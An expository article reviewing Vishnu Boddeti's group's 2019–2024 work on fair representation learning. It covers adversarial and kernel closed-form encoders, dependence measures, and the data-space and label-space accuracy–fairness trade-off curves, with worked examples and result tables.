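# Vishnu Naresh Boddeti's research on the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in learned representations

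## Fair representations and the first exact solutions, 2019-2021

Vishnu Naresh Boddeti is a computer scientist at Michigan State University whose group works on computer vision and machine learning. Since 2019 the group has studied how much accuracy a model must lose when its designers remove information about a sensitive attribute, such as age or sex, from the model's internal description of its data.

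A neural network usually makes predictions in two steps. A function called the encoder turns the input X, such as a photograph or a row of census answers, into a shorter list of numbers, the representation Z. A second function, the predictor, then uses Z to guess the target Y. The sensitive attribute S is whatever the predictions should not depend on. In the Adult dataset, a set of 1994 US census records used throughout this literature, Y is whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year and S is the person's gender. Predictions can still depend on gender after the gender column is deleted from X, because other columns correlate with it.

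Three criteria of group fairness matter here. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, and the gap between the rates is called the demographic parity violation (DPV). Equal opportunity requires equal rates only among people whose true label is positive, and its gap is abbreviated EOD. Equalized odds requires equal rates within each true label, so false positive rates must match too, and its gap is abbreviated EOOD.

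Invariance means that Z is statistically independent of S, and it guarantees demographic parity for any predictor that uses only Z. Such a predictor outputs "positive" for some set of values of Z. If Z has the same distribution in every group, the chance of landing in that set is also the same in every group. Sadeghi's 2023 dissertation, *Invariant Representation Learning via Functions in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, which Boddeti supervised, gives this as the reason to work on Z rather than directly on the predictions, since any new predictor later trained on Z alone will also satisfy demographic parity. Invariance does not guarantee the other two criteria.

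### What parity costs in a simple case

In an example with two groups of 100 loan applicants, 60 would repay in group A and 40 in group B. A perfect predictor accepts exactly those who would repay, so its acceptance rates are 0.60 and 0.40 and its DPV is 0.20. Its EOD is 0 because it accepts every applicant who would repay in both groups.

If both groups must have the same acceptance rate p, group A's error rate is at least |0.60 − p| and group B's is at least |0.40 − p|, because each wrong decision changes a group's count of acceptances by one. These two minimums add up to 0.20 for any p between 0.40 and 0.60, and to more outside that range. The groups are equally large, so the overall error rate is at least half the sum, or 0.10, and accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

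Suppose instead that the acceptance rates, a and b, may differ by up to d, where d is at most 0.20. The two error rates then sum to at least (0.60 − a) + (b − 0.40) = 0.20 − (a − b), which is at least 0.20 − d. Accuracy is therefore at most 1 − (0.20 − d)/2, or 95% when d = 0.10.

The cap is the same for every p in the range, but the choice of p changes which applicants are misclassified. With p = 0.50, the lender turns away 10 good applicants in A and accepts 10 bad ones in B, for an EOD of 0.17. With p = 0.60, it turns away no good applicants and the EOD is 0, but it accepts a third of B's bad applicants and none of A's, which violates equalized odds. To satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds, a predictor's output would have to be independent of the true label, and its accuracy would be 50%.

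This calculation gives the predictor the true Y and S, so the limit depends only on their joint distribution. Boddeti's group later named such a limit the label-space trade-off. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general result that, for two groups and a binary target, the groups' error rates sum to at least the difference in base rates minus the DPV. Their proof is the argument above written as a triangle inequality, and it holds for every encoder, predictor and training method.

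The bound adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size. Zhao and Gordon report that 67.3% of the Adult sample are men, and that 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women are high earners, a difference of 19.7 percentage points. A predictor with perfect parity could make all its errors on women, the smaller group, and lose only about 6.4 points of overall accuracy.

Real models have error well above this lower bound. When Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on Adult with no fairness term, its DPV was 0.189 and its two error rates summed to 0.275. A strong fairness term cut the DPV to 0.032 and raised the sum to 0.295, where the bound requires only 0.165. Most of the error was present without the fairness term, since census answers do not determine income. The bound does not account for X, so it cannot show whether a better encoder could have removed some of the remaining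 0.13.

In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, first circulated in 2020, Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022) also studied the trade-off curve, the best accuracy attainable at each level of unfairness. They assumed that X fully determines both Y and S and measured accuracy by the information that Z carries about Y. For binary classification, they computed the two ends of the curve exactly: the most that Z can carry about Y when it carries nothing about S, and the least that it must carry about S when it keeps everything about Y. In the loan example, a Z that carries nothing about S can carry at most 0.8 of a possible 1 bit about Y. Between the ends, they could show only that a straight line is attainable, by randomizing between the two representations. For regression, they derived a whole curve, which is exact under a regularity condition that Gaussian features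 satisfy.

In *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021) wrote that nearly all such work gives bounds without the encoders that achieve them. They intended their closed-form solution to fill this gap. Their description is slightly unfair to the work on the regression frontier, but it is correct about the missing encoders.

### Adversarial training and why it is unstable

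Practitioners meanwhile had a method with little theory behind it. Adversarial representation learning trains three functions together: the encoder, the predictor, and an adversary that tries to guess S from Z. The encoder minimizes

(1 − λ) × (predictor's loss on Y) − λ × (adversary's loss on S),

where the trade-off weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much fairness counts against accuracy. A training round has three steps. The predictor improves its guess of Y while the other two stay fixed, then the adversary improves its guess of S, and then the encoder changes Z so as to help the first and hinder the second. After training, the experimenter freezes the encoder and trains a fresh adversary on its output, because the one used in training is only a stand-in for whoever might attack the representation later.

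The encoder and the adversary push the same quantity in opposite directions, so training may not converge, as a toy game shows. One player chooses x to minimize the product xy, and the other chooses y to maximize it. The only equilibrium is at x = y = 0, but if both players follow their gradients, the point (x, y) always moves at right angles to the line joining it to the equilibrium. It therefore circles the equilibrium, and with finite steps it spirals outward.

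Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021), in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, list the practical consequences: training is slow, needs very small steps, and can settle at points that do not solve the problem. Fairness is also overestimated when the adversary has not reached its own optimum, because a better adversary would find information in Z that this one misses.

### The maximum-entropy method

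The group's first approach, presented at CVPR in 2019, was to change the encoder's goal. Roy and Boddeti's *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* starts from a flaw in the usual loss. Suppose S has three classes and the first is the true one. An adversary that gives them probabilities 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50 gets the same loss as one that gives each class a third, because both assign the true class the same likelihood, although the first adversary has plainly learned something. An encoder that keeps lowering the true class's likelihood can make the adversary confidently wrong, and for a two-valued attribute a confidently wrong answer reveals as much as a right one.

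Roy and Boddeti therefore trained the encoder to maximize the entropy of the adversary's output, which measures the adversary's uncertainty over all the classes. They solved part of the problem exactly. For any fixed encoder, the best predictor and the best adversary output the true conditional probabilities of Y and S given Z. They still trained the encoder by gradient descent. In a test game with one weight per player and the predictor's weight held at zero, standard training circled the stationary point, while the entropy version converged to it.

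Their clearest experiment used Extended Yale B, a set of face photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. The target was the person's identity and the sensitive attribute was the direction of the light. Since the two are independent, an ideal encoder could reduce the adversary's accuracy at predicting the lighting to chance, 20%, without lowering identity accuracy. The adversary was 57% accurate after standard adversarial training and 40% accurate after the entropy method, which kept identity accuracy at 89%. Because 40% is still twice chance, the representation retained a good deal of lighting information.

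In principle, this method penalizes every kind of dependence between Z and S, because the entropy of an ideal adversary's predictions peaks only when Z is independent of S. But the adversary used in training is a small neural network, and training gives the encoder no incentive to remove dependence that this network fails to detect.

### An exact solution for linear players

Later in 2019, in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti made the encoder, predictor and adversary linear and measured both losses by squared error. This limited what the models could express but allowed a provable optimum. For a given encoder, ordinary least squares gives the best linear predictor and adversary, so only the encoder remains to be found. The remaining objective is neither convex nor differentiable, but it has a closed-form solution.

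Suppose the features of X are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Write C_XY and C_XS for the covariances of X with Y and with S. The solution depends on a single matrix,

B = λ C_XS C_XSᵀ − (1 − λ) C_XY C_XYᵀ.

For any direction in the input space, the matrix B weighs squared covariance with the sensitive attribute S against squared covariance with the target Y. The encoder keeps only the eigenvectors of B with negative eigenvalues, where the target outweighs the sensitive attribute. Their number is also the best length for the representation Z, which other methods set by trial and error.

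A case with two features shows the mechanism. Let S = X₁ and Y = 0.6X₁ + 0.8X₂.

| λ | Z (up to scale) | Variance of Y that Z explains | Variance of S that Z explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6X₁ + 0.8X₂ | 100% | 36% |
| 0.5 | X₁ + 3X₂ | 90% | 10% |
| close to 1 | X₂ | 64% | 0% |

If the features are Gaussian, all three points lie exactly on the regression frontier of Zhao and colleagues. Here, giving up the first tenth of the explained variance in Y removes almost three quarters of the variance in S that Z explained.

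The kernel extension replaces directions in X with non-linear functions of X. Each function is a weighted sum of similarity scores between the new input and every training example, and the weights follow from the same eigenvalue argument. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of training examples, unless one uses an approximation. The predictor and the adversary remain linear in Z.

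On Extended Yale B the exact solutions removed the lighting almost completely:

| Method | Adversary's accuracy (lighting; chance is 20%) | Identity accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 96% | 78% |
| Standard adversarial training | 57% | 89% |
| Maximum entropy | 40% | 89% |
| Linear closed form | 21% | 81% |
| Kernel closed form | 20% | 86% |

The kernel encoder's identity accuracy was three points lower than the neural networks'. Because lighting and identity are independent, this loss reflects the kind of encoder and the small training set of 190 images, not an inherent trade-off. Sadeghi and colleagues concede that their results do not carry over directly to deep networks.

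The theory rules out only linear dependence between Z and S, a much weaker guarantee than invariance. For example, if Z is always 0 for one group and is +1 or −1 with equal probability for the other, its average is 0 in both groups, so a linear adversary learns nothing about S. Yet a predictor that uses the absolute value of Z separates the groups perfectly and has a DPV of 1. In some experiments, Sadeghi and colleagues checked for such cases by testing with a two-layer neural network, which gives evidence about a particular dataset but no guarantee.

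### Kernel adversaries for a deep encoder

The 2021 paper's method, OptNet-ARL, reverses the arrangement. The encoder is again a deep network that takes raw data, while the predictor and the adversary are kernel ridge regressors, which are non-linear functions of Z fitted by squared error with a penalty on large weights. For any given Z, linear algebra gives the best predictor and the best adversary directly. The encoder is trained by following the gradient through that formula, so ordinary minimization replaces adversarial training in which all the models keep changing. To reduce computation, Sadeghi and colleagues solve for the regressors on one batch of data at a time. These solutions are exact for the batch, but the encoder reaches only a local optimum.

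OptNet-ARL was more stable than standard adversarial training on the German credit dataset, which covers 1,000 people, with creditworthiness as the target and age as the sensitive attribute. Always predicting the larger age group gives an adversary about 81% accuracy, and using the raw data gives it 87%. Over five runs of standard adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy averaged 87.1%, about the same as with the raw data, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. With OptNet-ARL, it averaged 80.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Accuracy in predicting creditworthiness was almost the same for the two methods, at 76.5% and 76.7%.

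The Adult result deserves less weight, although it looks even better. OptNet-ARL predicted income with 83.8% accuracy, while the adversary predicted gender with 67.4% accuracy in every run. That is the share of men in the data, so the adversary did no better than if it had labelled everyone a man. But on the base rates that Zhao and Gordon report, men are the majority of both low and high earners, so an adversary that knew each person's true income class would get the same score. A representation could therefore reveal the income class fully, with a DPV of 0.197, and still hold the adversary to 67%. Sadeghi and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.03 between income and gender on Adult and conclude that there is hardly any trade-off, but the same base rates imply a correlation of about 0.21.

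A kernel adversary detects non-linear patterns that a linear one misses, including the 0 and ±1 case above. But Sadeghi proved that under squared error, even an adversary free to use any function guarantees only that the average of S is the same at every value of Z. This amounts to full independence for a two-valued attribute, but not for a numerical one such as age. Suppose people are 20, 40 or 60 years old in equal numbers, and Z records only whether someone is 40. The average age is then 40 for both values of Z, and the adversary's squared error is as high as it can be, yet Z identifies every 40-year-old. The group's next paper dropped the adversary and measured the dependence between Z and S directly.

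## A formula for the cost of invariance, 2022

Sadeghi and colleagues first circulated *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* in 2021 and published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2022. The paper gives a formula for the encoder that best balances accuracy against invariance, within a certain family of encoders and under a particular measure of dependence.

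The ideal problem is to find the encoder f and the predictor with the lowest loss on Y, subject to a cap on the dependence between Z = f(X) and S. Lowering the cap step by step would trace out the whole trade-off curve. Because this is hard to solve, Sadeghi and colleagues define the optimal trade-off through a weighted sum:

T_Opt = minimum over f of { (1 − λ) × (lowest loss on Y that any predictor achieves from f(X)) + λ × Dep(f(X), S) }.

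Dep is any measure that is zero only when its two arguments are independent. At λ = 0 the sensitive attribute S does not affect the objective, and as λ approaches 1 the encoder must make Z independent of S. Adversarial training has the same form, with the negative of the adversary's loss in place of Dep. Even the weighted sum has no general solution when f can be any function, so Sadeghi and colleagues restricted the encoder and replaced both terms of the objective.

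### Kernels and the measure of dependence

A kernel is a function k(a, b) that scores how similar two data points are. The Gaussian kernel, which the experiments use, equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Every kernel generates a space of functions, each a weighted sum of similarity scores. For example, a positive weight on a 40-year-old in the training data produces a function of age that peaks at 40. With enough peaks and troughs, the Gaussian kernel can approximate any ordinary function as closely as one likes, a property called universality.

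The encoder's r coordinates all come from such a space. The only unknowns are the weights, and Z depends on them linearly. A deep network's output is not linear in its weights, so training one requires gradient descent, which may not reach the best solution.

The new dependence measure starts from the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005. Two variables are independent exactly when no transformation of one has any covariance with any transformation of the other. HSIC adds up the squared covariances over a complete set of transformations α of Z and β of S:

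HSIC(Z, S) = Σ_α Σ_β Cov²(α(Z), β(S)).

With universal kernels, this sum is zero only when Z and S are fully independent. One can compute it without listing the transformations, by checking whether pairs of people with similar values of S also tend to have similar values of Z.

HSIC creates a difficulty here because Z is already a kernel function of X. Transforming it again puts one kernel function inside another, and the problem no longer has a closed-form solution. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore transform only S:

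Dep(Z, S) = Σ_j Σ_β Cov²(Z_j, β(S)),

where Z_j is the j-th coordinate of Z. For a single coordinate, this equals the average, over random pairs of people, of the product of their deviations from the mean of Z, weighted by the similarity of their values of S. It is large when people with similar S fall on the same side of the mean.

This measure detects the dependence in the example where the squared-error adversary failed. In that example, people are 20, 40 or 60 years old in equal numbers, and Z records only whether someone is 40. Age itself has zero covariance with Z, but the transformation β that equals 1 at age 40 and 0 elsewhere has a covariance of 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9 with Z, so Dep is positive.

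The same measure replaces the loss on Y, so the encoder maximizes Dep(Z, Y). Kernels exist for both numbers and categories, so the formula can handle a binary target, such as employment, with a numerical sensitive attribute, such as age. The earlier results of Zhao and colleagues require Y and S to be of the same type. An organisation that wants to release data for unknown future uses could also maximize Dep(Z, X) to keep as much of the input as possible while removing S.

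Dependence on Y is not the same as accuracy. Sadeghi and colleagues prove that when λ = 0 and Y is not transformed, a linear function of the resulting Z predicts Y as well as any function of X, in squared error. They have no matching theorem for classification accuracy at other values of λ. In the related problem of choosing which input variables to keep, *On the Limitation of Kernel Dependence Maximization for Feature Selection* (2024) warns that maximizing kernel dependence on a response may drop variables needed to explain it.

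### The eigenvalue problem

Dep squares its covariances, so doubling Z would quadruple it. To fix the scale, Sadeghi and colleagues require the coordinates of Z to have unit variance and be uncorrelated with one another, up to a small penalty γ that discourages overly irregular functions. They show that an invertible transformation brings a representation into this form, so in principle the requirement doesn't change the information Z carries about Y or S.

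The task is now to maximize (1 − λ) Dep(Z, Y) − λ Dep(Z, S). Theorem 3 of the paper states that the best coordinates are solutions f of

[(1 − λ) Σ_YX\* Σ_YX − λ Σ_SX\* Σ_SX] f = τ (Σ_XX + γI) f.

Σ_YX is the kernel version of a covariance matrix and contains the covariances between functions of X and functions of Y. Σ_SX and Σ_XX are its counterparts for S and for X itself. The asterisk means transpose, and I is the identity. The bracket on the left weighs a function's dependence on Y against its dependence on S, and the right-hand side measures the function's variance. The eigenvalue τ is therefore the net gain from adding that function to Z as a coordinate of unit size.

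The best encoder with r coordinates uses the r solutions with the largest eigenvalues, and its objective value is the sum of those eigenvalues. Theorem 4 gives the finite-sample version, which replaces the Σ terms with matrices of similarity scores between training examples. Standard software can solve it.

As in the 2019 method, the eigenvalues also determine how long Z should be. Each coordinate adds its eigenvalue to the total, so it helps if the eigenvalue is positive, makes no difference if it is zero, and hurts if it is negative. The best length is the number of non-negative eigenvalues.

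A linear example with γ = 0 needs only a 2 × 2 matrix. Suppose X has two uncorrelated features of unit variance, whose covariances are 0.6 and 0.3 with Y, and 0.5 and 0 with S. The first feature is the better predictor of Y, but it is also the only one that carries information about S. With linear kernels the matrix on the left is the matrix B of the 2019 method with its sign reversed:

(1 − λ) × [0.36, 0.18; 0.18, 0.09] − λ × [0.25, 0; 0, 0],

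where the semicolons separate rows.

| λ | Weights on the two features | Dep(Z, Y) | Dep(Z, S) | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.45 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.73, 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.14 and −0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.09, 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.01 and −0.19 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 removes a third of the dependence on S and only 8% of the dependence on Y. Removing nearly all of the remaining dependence on S sacrifices much more of the dependence on Y, because the encoder must then discard the first feature almost entirely. At full invariance, Dep(Z, Y) is still 0.09, all of it from the second feature.

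At λ = 0.5 and 0.9 the second eigenvalue is negative, so Z should have one coordinate. If Z had two, the scale constraint would force it to be a rotation of X. Dep(Z, S) would then be 0.25 at every λ, because a rotation discards no information.

### What "exact" covers

In an April 2022 draft, *Characterizing the Fundamental Trade-offs in Learning Invariant Representations*, Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2022) described their curves as the exact fundamental trade-offs. The published paper calls its curve "near-optimal" and names it the kernel trade-off, K-T_Opt. Only the problem with both substitutions in place has an exact solution, and the formula gives its global optimum at every λ.

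Accuracy and DPV are different quantities from the two dependence terms, so an encoder not derived from the formula could achieve a better combination of accuracy and DPV than K-T_Opt does. A plot of K-T_Opt's accuracy against its DPV therefore shows trade-offs that are achievable, but not necessarily the best possible.

The second gap concerns invariance. Dep(Z, S) = 0 means that the average of each coordinate of Z is the same at every value of S, a condition called mean independence. An ideal squared-error adversary guarantees the reverse, that the average of S is the same at every value of Z. Each condition misses a case that the other detects:

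| Case | Ideal squared-error adversary | Dep(Z, S) | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 20, 40 and 60; Z records whether age is 40 | misses it | detects it | detects it |
| Z is 0 in one group and +1 or −1 in the other | detects it | misses it | detects it |

For a two-valued attribute such as sex, Dep therefore gives a weaker guarantee than an ideal adversary would.

To close this gap, Sadeghi and colleagues assume that Z and the transformed values β(S) are jointly normal, in which case zero covariance implies independence. They argue that the assumption is approximately true because Z is a low-dimensional projection of high-dimensional data. Each coordinate of Z is a weighted sum of similarity scores, one for each training example. They cite Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, who showed in 1984 that most such projections of most datasets are roughly normal.

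The argument is weak for the cases that matter most in fairness. The encoder picks a projection that separates the values of Y, not a typical one, and with a binary target a good Z may well form two clusters. Any function of a two-valued attribute takes at most two values, so it cannot be normally distributed. For such an attribute, it would be enough for Z to be normal within each group with the same spread, which an experimenter can check. The paper acknowledges that Dep measures only mean independence if the assumption fails. Later work removes the need for the assumption.

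A third limitation is that minimizing the weighted sum can miss any part of the trade-off curve that lies above a straight line between two other points on the curve. Suppose only three encoders were available, with losses of 0, 0.6 and 1 and dependences of 1, 0.6 and 0. The middle one is the best choice for anyone who can tolerate a dependence of 0.6 but not 1. Its weighted score is 0.6 at every λ, while the other two score λ and 1 − λ, one of which is always 0.5 or less, so the middle encoder is never selected. Every point the method does find is still a solution of the original capped problem.

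Theorem 5 bounds the sampling error, which is the difference between the best objective value on n training examples and the best value in the population, by a term proportional to r/√n. The proof derives a bound for one fixed encoder and then applies it to the maximum over all encoders, which requires a bound that holds for all of them at once. The rate is plausible because γ restricts how irregular the functions can be, but the proof does not establish the stated constant.

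### Experiments

Sadeghi and colleagues computed their encoder for 100 values of λ. To handle large datasets, they approximated the kernel with random Fourier features, a fixed number of randomly chosen cosine waves. For one dataset with about 53,000 training examples, a full table of similarity scores would have 2.8 billion entries. With 5,000 random features, its replacement has about 265 million entries, and the matrix in the eigenvalue problem has 25 million.

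They compared K-T_Opt with standard adversarial training, the group's 2019 kernel method, and a 2019 method by Novi Quadrianto and colleagues that penalizes the full HSIC but trains a neural network by gradient descent. They trained each neural network five times with different random seeds.

The first dataset is artificial and isolates the weakness of squared-error adversaries. In the April draft, it starts from three independent normal variables, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and the target is their absolute values. The first input is X₁ = cos(πU₁/6) and the first sensitive attribute is S₁ = sin(πU₁/6). The cosine is the same for U₁ and −U₁, so X₁ reveals the size of U₁ but not its sign. The average of S₁ is therefore 0 at every value of X₁, and X₁ does not help a squared-error adversary predict S₁. But S₁² = 1 − X₁², so X₁ determines S₁ except for its sign. A second sensitive attribute depends on U₂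 in a way that a squared-error adversary can partly detect, and U₃ is unrelated to either attribute. A fully invariant representation should keep only the information about U₃.

Standard adversarial training and the 2019 kernel method covered only a small part of the trade-off curve on these data, and neither reached independence at any λ. K-T_Opt covered almost the whole curve. Its advantage here comes from its dependence measure, Dep, which includes S₁² among its transformations.

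The method of Quadrianto and colleagues uses a stronger measure of dependence than K-T_Opt, but its trade-off curve was worse. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find the global optimum. This is likely, but the methods also differ in encoder type and accuracy term, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. In the April draft, two adversarial methods whose losses can in principle detect every kind of dependence also did worse than the closed-form solution, and their results varied widely between runs.

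The artificial data also provided a test of the normality assumption. Sadeghi and colleagues plotted Dep against kernel canonical correlation, another measure that is zero only under full independence, and the two rose together. They stress that Dep approaches 0 as the correlation does, but this must happen under any distribution, because independent variables have no covariance. The useful evidence is that, conversely, the encoders with low Dep also had low correlation. In the draft, census data showed nearly the same pattern with a normalized HSIC. For real data, the plots in the published paper compare Dep with the DPV of one predictor's output. This is a weaker test, because another predictor might use dependence that the first one ignores.

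Sadeghi and colleagues used two real datasets: Folktables, a collection of US census records designed as a successor to Adult, and CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs. The Washington State portion of Folktables has 76,225 people with 16 features each, and the task was to predict employment without dependence on age. K-T_Opt gave a better and more stable curve than the other methods, while standard adversarial training varied greatly between runs. On the New York portion, where the target has four categories, K-T_Opt did not cover the whole curve. They suggest that the weighted sum may be why.

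On CelebA, the target was whether a person has high cheekbones, and the sensitive attributes were age and sex, both recorded as categories. The 2019 kernel method did as well as K-T_Opt. Any function of a categorical S is a weighted sum of yes-or-no indicators, one for each category, so a linear measure applied to the indicators already includes every transformation of S, and the same holds for Y. The older formula should therefore do about as well as the 2022 one when the target and the sensitive attribute are both categorical, as in many fairness problems. The 2022 measure improves on the linear one mainly when at least one of them is numerical, as age is in the census data.

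On the artificial data, the best length of Z is 15 at λ = 0 and falls to 1 as λ approaches 1. When Sadeghi and colleagues kept the length at 15 for every λ, the trade-off curve was worse at every level and never reached independence, for the same reason that adding a second coordinate makes the result worse in the two-feature example.

In the other test, they deleted age from the Washington inputs. Every method's curve stayed almost the same, and K-T_Opt's became slightly worse. The other features still reveal age, and having the age column can even help an encoder remove that information. Suppose one feature is the sum of a person's age and a skill unrelated to age. An encoder that also has the age column can subtract age and keep only the skill, but without the column it can't separate the two.

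All these results concern demographic parity, which the paper notes is unsuitable for some applications. It proposes handling equal opportunity and equalized odds by measuring the dependence between Z and S among people with the same true label. The group carried out this extension in 2024.

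## Two limits on accuracy and fairness, and a test of 1,000 models, 2024

The 2022 formula covers only demographic parity, and it cannot learn from raw pixels because it works on ready-made features. Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti removed both restrictions in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2024. They also defined two limits on accuracy and fairness, estimated both from data, and compared more than 1,000 public image models with the estimates.

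### The two curves

The data-space trade-off (DST) is the best trade-off curve for any model that must predict from the given input X. Each trade-off weight λ gives one point on the curve, at the encoder f that minimizes the weighted sum from the 2022 paper with the dependence term changed to Dep(f(X), S | Y = y). This term measures the dependence between f(X) and S among people with the same true label, so it suits equal opportunity and equalized odds. For demographic parity, the term drops the condition on Y.

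The label-space trade-off (LST), the kind of limit in the loan example, has the same objective, but Z can be any function of the true Y and S. The LST is therefore never below the DST.

The two curves divide a plot of accuracy against unfairness into three regions. Results below the DST are possible with the given inputs, results between the curves are "possible with extra data", and results above the LST are impossible for any method. Dehdashtian and colleagues suggest using the plot to diagnose what a model needs, which is better training if it falls far below the DST and better data if it is already on it.

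For example, let Y and S be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the only input be their sum, X = Y + S. When X is 0 or 2, Y is certain. When X is 1, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so overall accuracy cannot exceed 75%. X = 0 occurs only in the group S = 0, and X = 2 only in the group S = 1. Demographic parity therefore requires predicting Y = 1 equally often at X = 0 and X = 2, which lowers accuracy to 50%. The DST is a straight line from 50% accuracy at a DPV of 0 to 75% at a DPV of 0.5. The LST is 100% throughout, because Y is independent of S, so perfect predictions satisfy parity. An extra input that revealed S would close the gap between the DST and the LST, since the model could then compute Y = X − S.

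Dehdashtian and colleagues give two reasons for a gap that widens as λ rises. One is this entanglement of Y and S in the input. The other is that when Y depends on S, an encoder that discards S also discards information about Y.

### Why the label-space curve is often flat

A perfect predictor has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in every group, so its EOD and EOOD are both zero. The LST is therefore flat at 100% accuracy for equal opportunity and equalized odds.

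Demographic parity does not depend on the true label. A perfect predictor's DPV equals the difference in base rates, so the LST for parity is flat only when the base rates are equal. In the loan example, the LST falls to 90%.

Dehdashtian and colleagues conclude that EOD and EOOD are more practical measures than DPV because they do not require a loss of accuracy. This is true of the ideal predictor if the recorded labels are correct, but a real model can still lose accuracy. For example, when X = Y + S, a predictor that accepts everyone with X of at least 1 achieves equal opportunity at the full 75% accuracy, but requiring equalized odds reduces accuracy to 50%.

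### How U-FaTE estimates the curves

The Utility-Fairness Trade-Off Estimator (U-FaTE) combines a neural network with the closed-form solution of 2022. It estimates the DST in five steps:

1. A feature extractor turns the raw input into features. For photographs, this is a neural network made of the first two blocks of ResNet-18, a standard image model, and a layer of 2,048 units.
2. While the extractor stays fixed, the eigenvalue formula gives the best kernel encoder for the current features.
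3. While the encoder stays fixed, gradient descent changes the extractor so as to increase (1 − λ) Dep(Z, Y) − λ Dep(Z, S | Y = y). Training then returns to the encoder, and the two updates alternate.
4. After this training, a small neural network learns to predict Y from Z with an ordinary classification loss. Its accuracy and its measured EOD, EOOD or DPV give one point on the plot.
5. The experimenter repeats the procedure for many values of λ, with five random seeds for each.

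Dehdashtian and colleagues set the length of Z to one less than the number of target classes, so Z is a single number when the target is yes-or-no. The eigenvalue argument supports this choice because a two-valued Y has only one independent transformation, so at most one function of the features can have a positive eigenvalue.

To handle equal opportunity, they compute the 2022 dependence measure only on people whose true label is positive:

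Dep(Z, S | Y = 1) = Σ_j Σ_β Cov²(Z_j, β(S) | Y = 1).

With n training examples, of which n₁ are positive, the encoder comes from the eigenvectors u of

[(1 − λ)/n² × LᵀHK_YHL − λ/n₁² × L₁ᵀHK_SHL₁] u = τ [LᵀHL/n + γI] u.

K_Y contains the similarity scores between values of Y, K_S contains those between values of S, and LLᵀ contains those between the features. H subtracts averages. L₁ contains only the rows of L for positive examples, and in the second term K_S and H also cover only those examples. For equalized odds, the second term becomes a sum of such terms, one for each true label.

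Conditioning changes which representations the objective penalizes. In the loan example, a Z equal to the true label has a covariance of 0.05 with group membership across all 200 applicants, so the parity version penalizes it. The equal-opportunity version does not, because it considers only applicants who would repay. For them, Z is always 1, so the covariance is zero.

These equations follow the paper's appendix because the main text appears to contain misprints. In the main text, the sum of covariances lacks the square, the eigenvalue equation uses λ for two different quantities, and the LST objective adds the dependence on S instead of subtracting it. The project page for *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* gives the LST objective with the sign that penalizes dependence.

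Like the 2022 measure, the new one compares only the groups' averages of Z, so it can miss other differences between them. U-FaTE plots the measured EOD, so its curve would show any resulting unfairness, but the search for a fair encoder may still go in the wrong direction.

For the LST, the extractor takes Y and S as inputs, plus X to make training more stable. With a yes-or-no target, this estimate is hardly necessary because the exact curve can be calculated from the base rates. The exact curve is still useful for checking U-FaTE, whose LST estimates for EOD and EOOD are almost flat at 100%, as they should be. The paper does not make this check for DPV, where the right answer is less obvious.

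### Comparison with earlier methods

Dehdashtian and colleagues compared U-FaTE with standard adversarial training, the maximum-entropy method, OptNet-ARL, the HSIC method of Quadrianto and colleagues, and K-T_Opt. As in the 2022 paper, the task on CelebA was to predict high cheekbones without dependence on sex and age, and the task on the Washington State portion of Folktables was to predict employment without dependence on age.

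Most of the earlier methods came close to the best accuracy but could not reach every level of fairness. Standard adversarial training covered the whole fairness range, but its results varied most from run to run. For demographic parity, K-T_Opt's curve was the most stable and the closest to the estimated DST, but it also did not cover the whole range on either dataset. K-T_Opt and U-FaTE use the same weighted sum and dependence measure, so the most likely reason for their different results is that only U-FaTE can learn new features for each λ.

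For EOD and EOOD, the estimated gap between the DST and the LST is about 20 percentage points of accuracy where the fairness requirement is loose and about 40 where it is strict. The LST is flat at 100% for these criteria, so the gap widens only because the DST falls. On these inputs, even enforcing equal opportunity or equalized odds is estimated to reduce accuracy.

The third dataset, FairFace, contains face photographs with labels for sex and for seven racial groups. Here sex was the target and race the sensitive attribute. Dehdashtian and colleagues write that no trade-off exists on this task, so they report one result for each method and criterion. Each cell below gives accuracy and then the gap in percentage points:

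| Method | Trained for EOD | Trained for EOOD | Trained for DPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training (ARL) | 93.39%, 1.34 | 91.60%, 3.04 | 92.49%, 6.09 |
| HSIC with gradient descent | 91.02%, 1.33 | 93.43%, 2.13 | 91.41%, 5.91 |
| OptNet-ARL | 92.94%, 1.70 | 93.39%, 2.34 | 93.33%, 5.80 |
| U-FaTE, estimate of DST | 96.17%, 0.263 | 97.93%, 1.126 | 94.39%, 3.082 |
| U-FaTE, estimate of LST | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 | 100%, 3.10 |

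For equal opportunity, the DST estimate is almost three points more accurate than standard adversarial training, and its gap is a fifth as large. In the last column, the DST estimate has nearly the same DPV as the LST estimate. The LST estimate is perfectly accurate, so its predictions are the true labels and its DPV is the difference in base rates. U-FaTE's remaining DPV is therefore about as large as that difference.

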